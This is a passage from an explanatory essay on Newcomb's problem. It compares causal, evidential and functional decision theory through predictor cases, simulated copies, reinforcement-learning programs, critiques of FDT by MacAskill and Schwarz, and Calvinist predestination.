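Collecting the data would take some deceit, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. Neal's Predictor therefore puts a sample of people through what they believe is the real game, with bribed witnesses vouching for its record. If it can't predict their choices as accurately as it claimed, it repeats the test on new samples, claiming a lower accuracy each time, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims.

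A little evidence suggests that modest accuracy is possible. The prediction program in Shafir and Tversky's experiment was fictitious, but they later found a simple rule, based on each person's answers to earlier questions, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

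Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes if the Predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take only one, and evidential decision theory clearly favours doing so.

### What the chooser may know

EDT favours taking one box only if the chooser also regards her own choice as evidence of the forecast. In a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that she could have worked this out beforehand, because she knew what Cassandra had asked and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. EDT therefore favoured taking both, as it does for someone who can see into both boxes.

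In another of Neal's examples, one person in ten belongs to a group in which 40 per cent take one box, and nobody outside the group ever does. The Predictor can be right about 94 per cent of one-boxers and 94 per cent of two-boxers by forecasting one-boxing for 94 per cent of the group and for nobody else. A chooser who knows this and knows whether she is in the group can tell that her chance of finding the million is 94 per cent if she is and zero if she isn't, whatever she chooses. Her choice is evidence about what is in the box only if she doesn't know whether she is in the group.

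The Predictor therefore has to keep some information from choosers, for example by using gene variants that people don't know they have. A chooser can know her own group as long as she has no reason to think it differs from the others. Suppose there are two groups, the Predictor is right 70 per cent of the time overall, and she has no idea how either group tends to choose. If the groups are the same size, she should expect it to be right about her 70 per cent of the time. If hers is only a fifth of the population, the figure falls to 63 per cent. Some prior opinions about how the groups choose would lower it to 29 per cent.

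The chooser's knowledge of her own thinking is a bigger problem. If she hits on an unusual argument for taking both boxes, she may doubt that a Predictor using statistics could have foreseen it. Neal accepts that it may be hard to ensure that real choosers have no such doubts, but he needs only a realistic case that people can imagine. He argues well that the Predictor could be accurate enough. It is less clear that a thoughtful person would keep treating herself as typical, and if she didn't, EDT might also favour taking both boxes.

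### The same prediction for everyone

Neal also describes an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the Predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. It fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Suppose a chooser in Toronto knows that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the city's adults would take one box, and initially thinks these equally likely. If she considers herself typical, her own choice is evidence of what most people would do:

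P(full | one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, P(full | two boxes) is 0.2. EDT recommends taking one box, because the expected value is $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking two. CDT recommends taking two, because her choice has no effect on what other Torontonians would do.

The riches argument fails within the city because everyone there finds the same thing in the opaque box. Two-boxers therefore always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, even though the two-boxers expected to be poor and the one-boxers expected to be rich.

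A one-boxer could revive the argument by comparing people from different cities. If 80 per cent of people took one box in half the cities and 20 per cent did in the rest, four in five one-boxers would find the million and four in five two-boxers would not. But this would be because most one-boxers live among other one-boxers. The example therefore vividly illustrates the opportunity reply, though evidential theorists already accept that the choice doesn't cause the million to be there.

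### From smoking to boxes

To persuade one-boxers, Neal starts from the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the person should smoke. The tickle defence allows EDT to recommend smoking too, so he changes the story. Everyone now wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but the lesion influences which decision theory people find convincing. Those who have it tend to reason causally and smoke, while those who lack it tend to abstain, and both groups think they are being rational. Because everyone has the craving, it doesn't reveal who has the lesion, so deciding to smoke really is a sign of cancer. Neal still thinks abstaining is pointless, and he thinks taking only one box is pointless for the same reason.

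In Newcomb's problem, the link between the choice and the forecast is harder to picture. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, food and reading, and perhaps in how they choose between boxes. The Predictor might use church lists, library loans or bowling scores. A chooser doesn't know which of these matter, but under every possible explanation she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Neal suspects that one-boxers fall into "quasi-magical" thinking because they can't picture so many possible causes at once.

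The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument with a Predictor that reads a single gene. In his example, a chooser can pay $500 to learn which variant she has. She would take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock thinks she should save the $500 and take both now. Ahmed answers that the test would change her problem, because her choice would no longer be a sign of what is in the box.

In the matching smoking case, an evidential chooser would want to avoid the test, like the evidential chooser in Wells's Viewcomb. Neal suggests instead that she would pay for the test and then smoke regardless, which he finds irrational. With Pollock's gene, if the variants are equally common and the Predictor is 80 per cent accurate, paying for the test and then taking both boxes is worth $500,500 to her, while taking one box without the test is worth $800,000.

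Evidential theorists can also resist Neal's first step. The tickle defence gives them a reason to smoke in the usual story, but not when the lesion works through people's decision theories. They could therefore smoke in the first case and abstain in the second without contradicting themselves. Neal's argument will mainly convince people who feel that it makes no difference whether the lesion works through a craving.

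### Examining the brain

A brain scan might only give the Predictor more data for a statistical forecast, or it might detect a decision as it forms. Peter Slezak suggested in 2013 that a Predictor could use electrical signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal objects that this leaves the chooser less than half a second to deliberate after the forecast.

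An earlier scan would have to reveal how she will respond to thoughts she hasn't had yet. A memory that surfaces as she deliberates, or a pencil that breaks in the middle of a calculation, could change her mind. Data about other people are little help, because nobody else's brain has the same fine detail. Neal concludes that a Predictor could be right 99.99 per cent of the time only by simulating her thoughts, along with the room she will be sitting in.

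Nobody can copy a person today, and quantum physics rules out perfectly copying an unknown physical state without disturbing the original. Neal thinks a close but imperfect copy of a person is probably possible in principle, though some people's copies would quite often choose differently from them.

### Running a copy

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) called simulation "the potentially predictive process par excellence". To predict whether someone will take the $1,000, one makes a replica of her, puts it in a replica of her situation and watches what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It needn't be very accurate, since EDT favours one-boxing even if the replica's choice predicts hers only slightly better than chance. Another person can therefore serve as the replica, so Lewis regarded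 a prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side.

Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such replicas without asking how the chooser knows she isn't one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005) that she can't know. She could base her decision on anything in her memory. For example, she might remember an annoying counsellor at summer camp, count the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", and take one box because the total, 27, is odd. If a Predictor could foresee that, it could foresee anything else about her, so Aaronson concludes that it must contain a second instance of her. She can't prove she is the original by pinching herself, because the copy would do the same.

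One reader of the post objected that the Predictor has to forecast only a single choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. If Aaronson's argument became famous, the reader added, the Predictor would only need to check whether the chooser had heard of it and accepted it. This is also a problem for Neal, since someone who decided years ago may be very predictable without any simulation. The case for a full copy is stronger for people who are still undecided.

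### The arithmetic

Suppose the Predictor runs one copy, fills the original's opaque box if the copy chooses one box, and leaves it empty otherwise. If the chooser is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the copy, choosing one box *causes* the Predictor to give the original $1,000,000. Let *c* be her credence that she is the copy, and suppose she wants the original to have the money either way. Then under CDT

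U(one box) − U(two boxes) = *c* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *c*) × $1,000

Neal sets *c* at one half, which makes one-boxing $499,500 better. This figure doesn't depend on believing that the copy and the original will choose alike. When they almost always do, the advantage of one-boxing under EDT is nearly $999,000, because it includes what her choice indicates about the other chooser.

A less accurate Predictor might run a copy of the chooser only some of the time. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes one that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it runs a copy and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. Philosophers disagree about what the chooser should believe. She might give heads and tails equal credence and split the credence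 for tails equally between being the copy and being the original, which makes *c* one quarter. Or she might give equal credence to being the original after heads, the original after tails and the copy after tails, which makes *c* one third.

| Credence that she is the copy | Advantage of one-boxing under CDT |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | $499,500 |
| 1/3 | about $332,667 |
| 1/4 | $249,250 |
| 1/1,001 | $0 |
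| 0 | −$1,000 |

CDT therefore favours one box unless she is almost certain that she is the original.

If the Predictor runs several copies of the chooser, the best strategy may be to choose partly at random. Neal considers a case with three copies, in which the Predictor follows the majority. The original and her copies do best if each independently takes both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000. The original gains an extra $1,000 when she takes both, and a single copy that does so is outvoted by the other two. On average this strategy earns only eight cents more than always taking one box, but Neal thinks it refutes the idea that the original and her copies are a single person who must always make the same choice.

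Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends beyond Newcomb's problem. They prove that a causal chooser can often find credences about being a copy under which CDT permits the policy with the best average result. But CDT may permit bad policies too. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one sister does best by cooperating with about 88 per cent probability. The same credences also permit her to cooperate with about 36 per cent probability, the worst policy available. In some problems where a slight change in the chooser's policy makes the Predictor's response jump, no reasonable credences would lead her to the best policy.

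### Doubts about being the copy

The argument depends on the copy being conscious. Neal assumes *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how something works and not on what it is made of. If the copy has no experiences, a conscious chooser knows that she is the original. Neal would then treat the copy as one more statistical method and take both boxes. But a chooser would have to be very confident that copies aren't conscious to take both boxes for this reason. If she thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that they are, her credence that she is a copy should be at least half a per cent, about five times the minimum for one-boxing under CDT.

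The copy may also have no interest in the original's money, since the Predictor will presumably switch it off soon after it chooses. If the chooser wouldn't care about the money as a copy, she should choose as if she were the original, and CDT favours two boxes. Neal doubts that this indifference is coherent, since the copy has the original's memories and character, and people already care about their future selves, who also differ from them somewhat. The copy needn't care much for CDT to favour one box. If the chooser thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the original, the copy need only value the original's money more than a thousandth as much as its own.

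One of Aaronson's readers suggested that a chooser who may be inside a simulation can't assume the boxes' contents are already fixed, because whoever runs the simulation could wait for her choice before deciding what to put in them. Aaronson replied that she is still trying to make the real person rich, and that the real boxes obey ordinary physics.

The case does seem to break the terms of the problem, because the chooser is supposed to know that the Predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and someone who might be a copy doesn't know this. Neal accepts that one could exclude the case on these grounds, but he thinks this would also exclude any nearly perfect Predictor. If one allows the case, CDT, like EDT, favours taking one box. Either way, he thinks the strong intuition for one-boxing with a nearly perfect Predictor is no evidence for EDT. This conclusion requires that nearly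 perfect prediction always involves a conscious copy, which is the least secure part of his argument.

Cooper and colleagues mention a bolder idea that doesn't require an actual simulation. Perhaps the chooser should treat anything that is certain to match her behaviour as a copy of herself, however it works. A causal theorist such as Lewis has little reason to accept this, because a list of names that happens to match people's choices would then count as a set of copies.

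### Programs that learn

A Predictor can copy a computer program exactly and run it on a faster machine, so predicting the program's choice doesn't require any advance in brain science. Neal agrees that the prediction could be perfect if the program's surroundings were artificial too, but he considers this a different problem from the standard one about humans, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would create two conscious beings or one.

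*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one test that works this way, in which a program acts repeatedly and receives rewards. After each action, the test reruns the program on the same history with all past rewards set to zero. The program gains a point if it chooses the same action in the rerun and loses a point otherwise, so it earns rewards by ignoring the ones it has already received.

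In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what programs learn when their surroundings respond to their *policy*, the probabilities with which they choose each action. In the researchers' everyday example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often once they know that it avoids risks. The programs estimate the reward for each action from experience and increasingly choose whichever action has the highest estimate.

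In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 points and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. If the program takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, the Predictor fills that box with the same probability. One-boxing then earns 10*p* points on average, and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5. Because two-boxing earns 5 points more for any value of *p*, the program does it more often, and *p* falls. If the program ends up always taking both boxes, it gets 5 points a round, when it could have had 10 by always taking only the opaque box.

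Bell and colleagues proved that such a program can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy if it keeps trying every action, its estimates become accurate, and it eventually chooses the best-looking action almost always. A policy is ratifiable if a program following it has no reason to prefer any other action. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. A program that stops experimenting might keep taking one box, because it would never learn what two-boxing pays.

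Some programs never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will go wherever it predicts he will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a program that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate can't settle on it.

These results depend on what the Predictor can foresee. In Bell and colleagues' version, it knows how likely the program is to take one box but not what the program will do in a particular round. They note that if the Predictor instead predicted each action with a fixed accuracy, the program would face an ordinary learning problem. With an accurate enough Predictor, the program would learn to take one box, because the opaque box would usually be full when it did and usually empty when it took both.

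Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a program that compares whole policies instead of single actions. It chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed average payoff across the hypotheses it considers. With 10 points at stake in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent box, it took one box whenever the Predictor was more than 55 per cent accurate, the same threshold as EDT for those prizes. But the program already had the payoffs and the Predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment confirms that a program can one-box by working out which policy scores best, but it did not test whether a program could discover this from experience.

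## Functional decision theory

A Predictor that runs a copy of someone has already gone through the reasoning she is about to begin. Functional decision theory (FDT) builds on this overlap, but it doesn't require the copy to be conscious or the chooser to wonder whether she is the copy. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that she treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed rule that turns beliefs and goals into a choice. If the Predictor has worked out the same function's output, its forecast will match her choice unless something goes wrong. She should therefore ask which output would have the best results, counting everything that depends on it.

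Functional decision theory (FDT) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of artificial intelligence. MIRI describes it as the successor to Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, which he first discussed in 2009. People who follow timeless decision theory, like those who follow FDT, choose as if they were setting the output of an abstract computation, but they first update their beliefs based on what they see. Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, also from 2009, drops that step, and a draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later published the paper, which presents FDT, in a philosophy journal.

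### What the chooser imagines changing

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display 7,336 can be confident that the other does too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. On their view, an accurate forecast and the choice it predicts are related like the two displays, while the gene and smoking in the smoking lesion case are related more like the two colours.

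The three theories differ in which average payoff the chooser should maximise. Let U be her payoff, A her act, *x* what she has observed, and F(*x*) the output of her decision function for *x*.

EDT: E(U | A = *a*, *x*)

CDT: E(U | do(A = *a*), *x*)

FDT: E(U | do(F(*x*) = *a*))

As before, "do" means setting a variable from outside. In CDT, that variable is the physical act, so setting it leaves the forecast unchanged. In FDT, it is the function's output, so setting it changes both the act and any forecast based on working out that output. Under CDT and EDT, the chooser uses what she sees to revise her probabilities, whereas under FDT she uses it to identify which output she is setting.

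### The three problems step by step

In Newcomb's problem with a Predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, a follower of FDT compares two scenarios. If her function returns "one box", she takes one box and the million is probably there:

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

If it returns "two boxes", the Predictor has probably foreseen this:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box, even if she is almost certain by then that the million is there. To imagine taking both, she has to imagine her function returning a different output, and then the Predictor would probably have left the box empty.

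When both boxes are transparent, Yudkowsky and Soares have the Predictor leave the million only if it expects her to take one box *on seeing the million*. Suppose she sees it. The output she is setting is F(full), her response to a full box. If F(full) is "one box", she usually gets the million. If the Predictor errs, she finds that box empty and takes the $1,000:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

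If F(full) is "two boxes", the average is again $11,000. She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, whereas CDT and EDT favour taking both boxes. Under FDT, she gives weight to a scenario in which the box is empty, although she can see the million in it.

The smoking lesion differs because the agent's risk of cancer doesn't depend on her decision function. Changing the function's output changes only whether she smokes, so FDT favours smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, however, the lesion works by making people like smoking, so carriers and non-carriers feed different desires into the function, and she can't tell which desires she has. The function's output for carriers affects what she does only if she is a carrier. If smoking is worth $1,000, its advantage is therefore $1,000 multiplied by her credence that she has the lesion.

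Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion problem is badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it. If everyone around the agent followed evidential decision theory (EDT), nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation for her to worry about.

### Termites, blackmail and Death

They prefer a case where the tickle defence doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether this is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that she is receiving it because either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay.

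EDT favours paying, however well she knows herself, because paying would prove that the house is sound. But people who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, and they also lose $1,000 whenever their houses are sound. CDT and FDT both favour refusing.

In one blackmail problem, a computer program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT recommend paying. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive the threat. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens such people with probability *e*, refusing costs them an average of *e* × $1,000,000, so FDT recommends refusing only if *e* is below one in a thousand.

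Yudkowsky and Soares also add a $1,000 cost of fleeing to Death in Damascus. A follower of FDT stays, since Death will find her either way. A follower of CDT wavers, because deciding on either city makes the other look safer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the CDT follower would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave her a 50 per cent chance of escape, because she would choose as if she already had that chance. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists don't think CDT gets such cases wrong when properly spelled out.

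| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent boxes, million in view | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once home | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Computer blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
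| Death in Damascus, costly escape | Wavers | Stay | Stay |

### Matching the act to the disposition

Joyce's Rachel takes the $1,000 while wishing she were the type to refuse it, but a follower of FDT has no such wish. She would have wanted a disposition to refuse before the psychologist examined her, and her theory favours refusing when the offer comes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she therefore does not need to bind herself in advance, avoid information or replace her theory, at least in problems they regard as fair. Gauthier needed a further step to get from a useful disposition to a rational act, whereas FDT evaluates both with a single comparison.

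They add that anyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since its followers get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory from their children. MacAskill answers in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a parent's hopes should depend on the circumstances. If long-dead predictors have already filled the boxes, and the parent knows what is inside but the daughter doesn't, the parent should hope that she follows CDT.

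FDT doesn't remove every kind of regret, either. A blackmailer might threaten an FDT agent by mistake. She refuses to pay and loses $1,000,000 that she could have saved for $1,000. She may not wish she had started out with a different disposition, but she has good reason to regret her act. Rachel, by contrast, is content with her act but unhappy with her disposition. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* recommends using CDT to judge dispositions and acts separately, and accepting that the two judgments can conflict. It can then be right to become someone who refuses blackmail and also right to pay once the threat arrives.

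### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill's best-known objection describes a case where that regret would be extreme. Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or anyone's future predictions.

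CDT and EDT favour paying the $100. Under FDT, an output of "right" costs her $100, while an output of "left" carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death. Unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars, FDT favours taking the box with the bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates one of the most basic requirements of a decision theory, which is that someone who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

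Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, answers that a decision problem should include an account of how people come to face it. Nearly everyone disposed to go left finds no bomb and saves $100, so that policy has the best average result by the probabilities before the predictor acted. MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities can't be right in general. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but discovers that she prefers hummus should choose hummus. Demski agrees that she should, because policies can respond to evidence, and even by her earlier probabilities the best policy was to eat whichever she turned out to like. The bomb case differs because the policy affects how often people see a bomb.

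Another reader of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* noticed that the story leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, its choice shows only what she would do without one. She can go left when she sees no bomb and right when she sees one, which Dai's theory favours, so the objection holds only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

With that detail added, Demski's reply explains why someone might want to be disposed to go left. It explains less well why she should go left after learning that she is the one person in a trillion trillion for whom the disposition has failed. Parfit's threat-ignorer, who dies after ignoring a threat over a coconut, is in much the same position.

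Newer replies haven't closed this gap. A 2025 defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, argues that one-boxing must be right if we assume that the agent and the Predictor depend on the same function. MacAskill could grant the dependence and still deny that it gives the agent a reason to burn. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), whose title refers to the online forum where people developed many of these ideas, keeps the recommendations but presents them as a way of cooperating with one's past self. This makes the choice easier to understand, as something like loyalty to a plan, but it also raises the question Gauthier faced of why anyone should stay loyal to a plan that is about to kill her.

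### Supposing that a function returned something else

A follower of FDT has to compare several outputs of her function, although it can return only one of them in her situation. If it returns "one box", it does so by logical necessity, just as the sum comes to 7,336. To consider any other output, she must suppose something mathematically impossible, which philosophers call a *counterpossible* supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares assume she already has a correct map of what depends on her function. They describe working out such maps from observation and experiment as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

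Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, explains why this omission is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT favoured two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also hold a million dollars and a round square. FDT therefore needs a rule for which consequences to keep.

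He also asks whether supposing a different output in this problem changes the function's outputs in other problems. If it does, the chooser might pick an act because of the benefits of some other act in an unrelated problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason this way. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if a conjecture were false, and a chooser needs to judge only how a forecast of her act would change. But reasoning about a claim that might be false differs from supposing that something one has already worked out is false. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT has the same trouble in a deterministic world, where only one act is ever possible. Schwarz denies this, since a causal theorist who imagines taking one box can imagine deciding to take it, which involves no false mathematics.

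He suggests that they could have used a more ordinary supposition, that the chooser is the kind of person who takes one box in this problem. Such people are possible, whether or not they follow FDT. This would avoid the impossible mathematics, though someone would still have to say what else would be different if the chooser were that kind of person.

The 2026 critique *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* concludes that FDT is too underspecified to give any real recommendations, and that the recommendations people attribute to it are implausible. The first objection seems too strong for exact copies of a computer program, where it is fairly clear which things would change together, but it is much more serious for predictions about human beings.

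### When two things compute the same function

Even with a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions, the chooser would need to know whether the Predictor had evaluated *her* function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign on every result that would normally lack one and omits it from every result that would normally have one. The calculator gives the negative of the right answer if the sign has its usual meaning, but does ordinary arithmetic in different notation if the sign marks positive numbers in that country. He argues that nothing in the calculator itself determines which function it computes.

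The same would be true of a Predictor that simulates an agent's thoughts, so FDT might recommend one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another. A very permissive account of computation could even count some part of the US economy as running the agent's decision function, in which case she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

The draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT needs a notion of similarity between functions. Demski thinks other theories face related difficulties. For example, a program that follows EDT and can prove what it will do has trouble evaluating the acts it has ruled out. That may be so, but a causal theorist can evaluate taking both boxes without knowing what function anybody has computed.

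MacAskill also objects to a sudden change in what FDT recommends. Suppose a gene affects both how people choose and, by some mechanical route, whether the opaque box is full. Under FDT, this case is like the smoking lesion, and the chooser should take both boxes. Now suppose somebody reads the gene, predicts the choice and fills the box accordingly. Under FDT, the chooser should presumably take one box if the predictor's reasoning is sophisticated enough to represent the chooser's decision. Somewhere between the two cases, a tiny difference in the predictor's sophistication must therefore change what the chooser ought to do, which MacAskill finds implausible.

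### Schwarz on who does better

Schwarz calls some of FDT's advice "insane". Suppose paying a blackmailer $1 would save someone from ruin, and she will never be in such a position again. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz answers that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option. One defender of FDT replied on LessWrong that she might be only a hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's calculations, whose refusal keeps the real person safe. Schwarz is sure that he is real and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical.

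Schwarz accepts that purely selfish people might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT in a world like ours. But he would rather compare how people do in a given problem, however they came to face it, and by that test followers of CDT usually do better. When they can see the million, followers of CDT leave with $1,001,000 and followers of FDT leave with $1,000,000. FDT does better only if one also counts how often its followers find the million there. Schwarz admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

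He also thinks people can get many of FDT's benefits by caring about different things. Someone who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse blackmail even if she follows causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who can foresee this will leave her alone. The same approach works in many cases of cooperation, but not in Newcomb's problem, where only money matters.

Another of his cases involves no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT favoured remaining childless, the man might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT favours having children, and he ends up much worse off than a follower of CDT would.

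A reader objected that the story is inconsistent if every father in the line had to reason the same way. Schwarz replied that he meant a case where the father's choice only probably matches the son's. The example is more troubling for FDT than the blackmail cases, because the son gains nothing from his own disposition. He suffers by making the same choice that benefited him when his father made it.

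### Predictors that rely on statistics

FDT may also fail to recommend one-boxing in the most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. MacAskill imagines a Predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This Predictor hasn't evaluated anyone's decision function, so its forecast seems merely correlated with the choice, like the colours of the two calculators. FDT then favours taking both boxes.

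In Neal's example of a statistical Predictor with two groups, one-boxers average more than three times as much money as two-boxers, though Neal still favours two-boxing. If FDT also favours two-boxing here, the riches argument counts against it, because its followers end up poorer on average than one-boxers.

FDT's verdict might change if many of the people in the Predictor's sample also followed FDT. If her decision function had given a different output, those people would have chosen differently too, and the Predictor might have reached a different conclusion about the whole group. But if few people in the sample reason as she does, the output would barely affect the statistics.

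Demski suggested that supporters of FDT could accept two-boxing in cases like these. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the original argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the Predictor worked. Supporters can answer that FDT was meant to distinguish forecasts that track a person's reasoning from accidental correlations, and does so here. But they would then have to explain their smaller winnings by saying that the Predictor offered them less, which is the excuse they reject when causal theorists use it.

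## Heaven, hell and rewards settled in advance

Many seventeenth-century Calvinists believed that, before creating the world, God had chosen who would go to heaven (the *elect*) and who would go to hell. Nothing a person did could change God's decision, but many believers thought that a pious and hard-working life was a sign of election. If sin is more enjoyable than piety, a Calvinist deciding how to live faces much the same choice as someone deciding whether to take one box or both.

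### Piety or pleasure

Heaven replaces the $1 million, and the pleasures of sin replace the extra $1,000. In *Max Weber's Newcomb problem*, Bertram (2012) ranks the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | God has chosen her | God has not chosen her |
|---|---|---|
| Live piously | Self-denial, then heaven (second best) | Self-denial, then hell (worst) |
| Live for pleasure | Pleasure, then heaven (best) | Pleasure, then hell (third best) |

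By dominance, she should live for pleasure, since it makes her life better whether or not God has chosen her. The evidential argument is that she should live piously, because pious people are much more likely to be among the elect. Her piety would be strong evidence that she is going to heaven, which matters far more to her than a few decades of pleasure.

In *Predestination and the Wagers of Sin* (2009), Howell has Satan make the dominance argument to a man called Jacob. Satan knows whether Jacob is one of the elect but, like Nozick's onlooker behind the glass, would give the same advice either way. He would tell Jacob to sin, and he would have Jacob's interests at heart. If Jacob stays pious and reaches heaven, he may be annoyed to discover that he could have sinned and still got there. Howell's Calvinist answers that everyone who follows Satan's advice ends up in hell.

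In Newcomb's problem, though, the chooser knows the Predictor's record. A Calvinist hasn't seen who went to hell, so she has to accept the correlation between piety and election on the authority of scripture or her church. Calvin denied that the elect look any different from the damned in this life. If he was right, piety is no sign of election, and even EDT gives her no reason to be pious for the sake of heaven.

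### Weber's Calvinists

The sociologist Max Weber argued that the search for signs of election had helped to produce modern capitalism. He made the argument in two essays, published in 1904 and 1905, that became *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*. Calvin felt certain of his own salvation and told others to trust in Christ. Weber writes in the chapter *The Religious Foundations of Worldly Asceticism* that ordinary believers found this impossible and wanted to know whether they were among the elect. Their pastors told them that they had a duty to consider themselves chosen and to treat doubts as temptations of the devil, and that they could gain this confidence by working hard at their worldly occupations.

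Weber thought that good works could not earn these believers salvation but were indispensable as a sign of it, and were a means of "getting rid of the fear of damnation". A Catholic could confess a sin and make up for it, but a Calvinist had to live consistently well, because at every moment her conduct might show whether God had chosen her. Churches looked for signs too, and considered a person's state of grace before admitting her to Communion, which affected her social standing. Weber mentions that Oliver Cromwell's examiners tried to assess the state of grace of would-be preachers.

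Norkus (2002), in *Max Weber and Rational Choice*, explains how this was supposed to affect the economy. Weber held that rich Protestants in northern Europe reinvested their profits, while rich Italians bought estates and retired. He called fatalism the "logical" response to predestination and thought that only psychology could explain why believers worked so hard instead. Norkus points out that a causal theorist would agree that fatalism was logical and an evidential theorist would not, so Weber had unknowingly taken a side on Newcomb's problem. Norkus later published "Was Western Capitalism a Product of an Error in Reasoning?" in *Max Weber Studies* (2005).

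Norkus also uses a later theory of Nozick's, in which the value of an act is a weighted sum of its causal, evidential and symbolic values. The weights can vary between people and periods. Norkus suggests that when Weber described behaviour becoming more rational over the centuries, Weber may have been describing people giving more weight to causal value.

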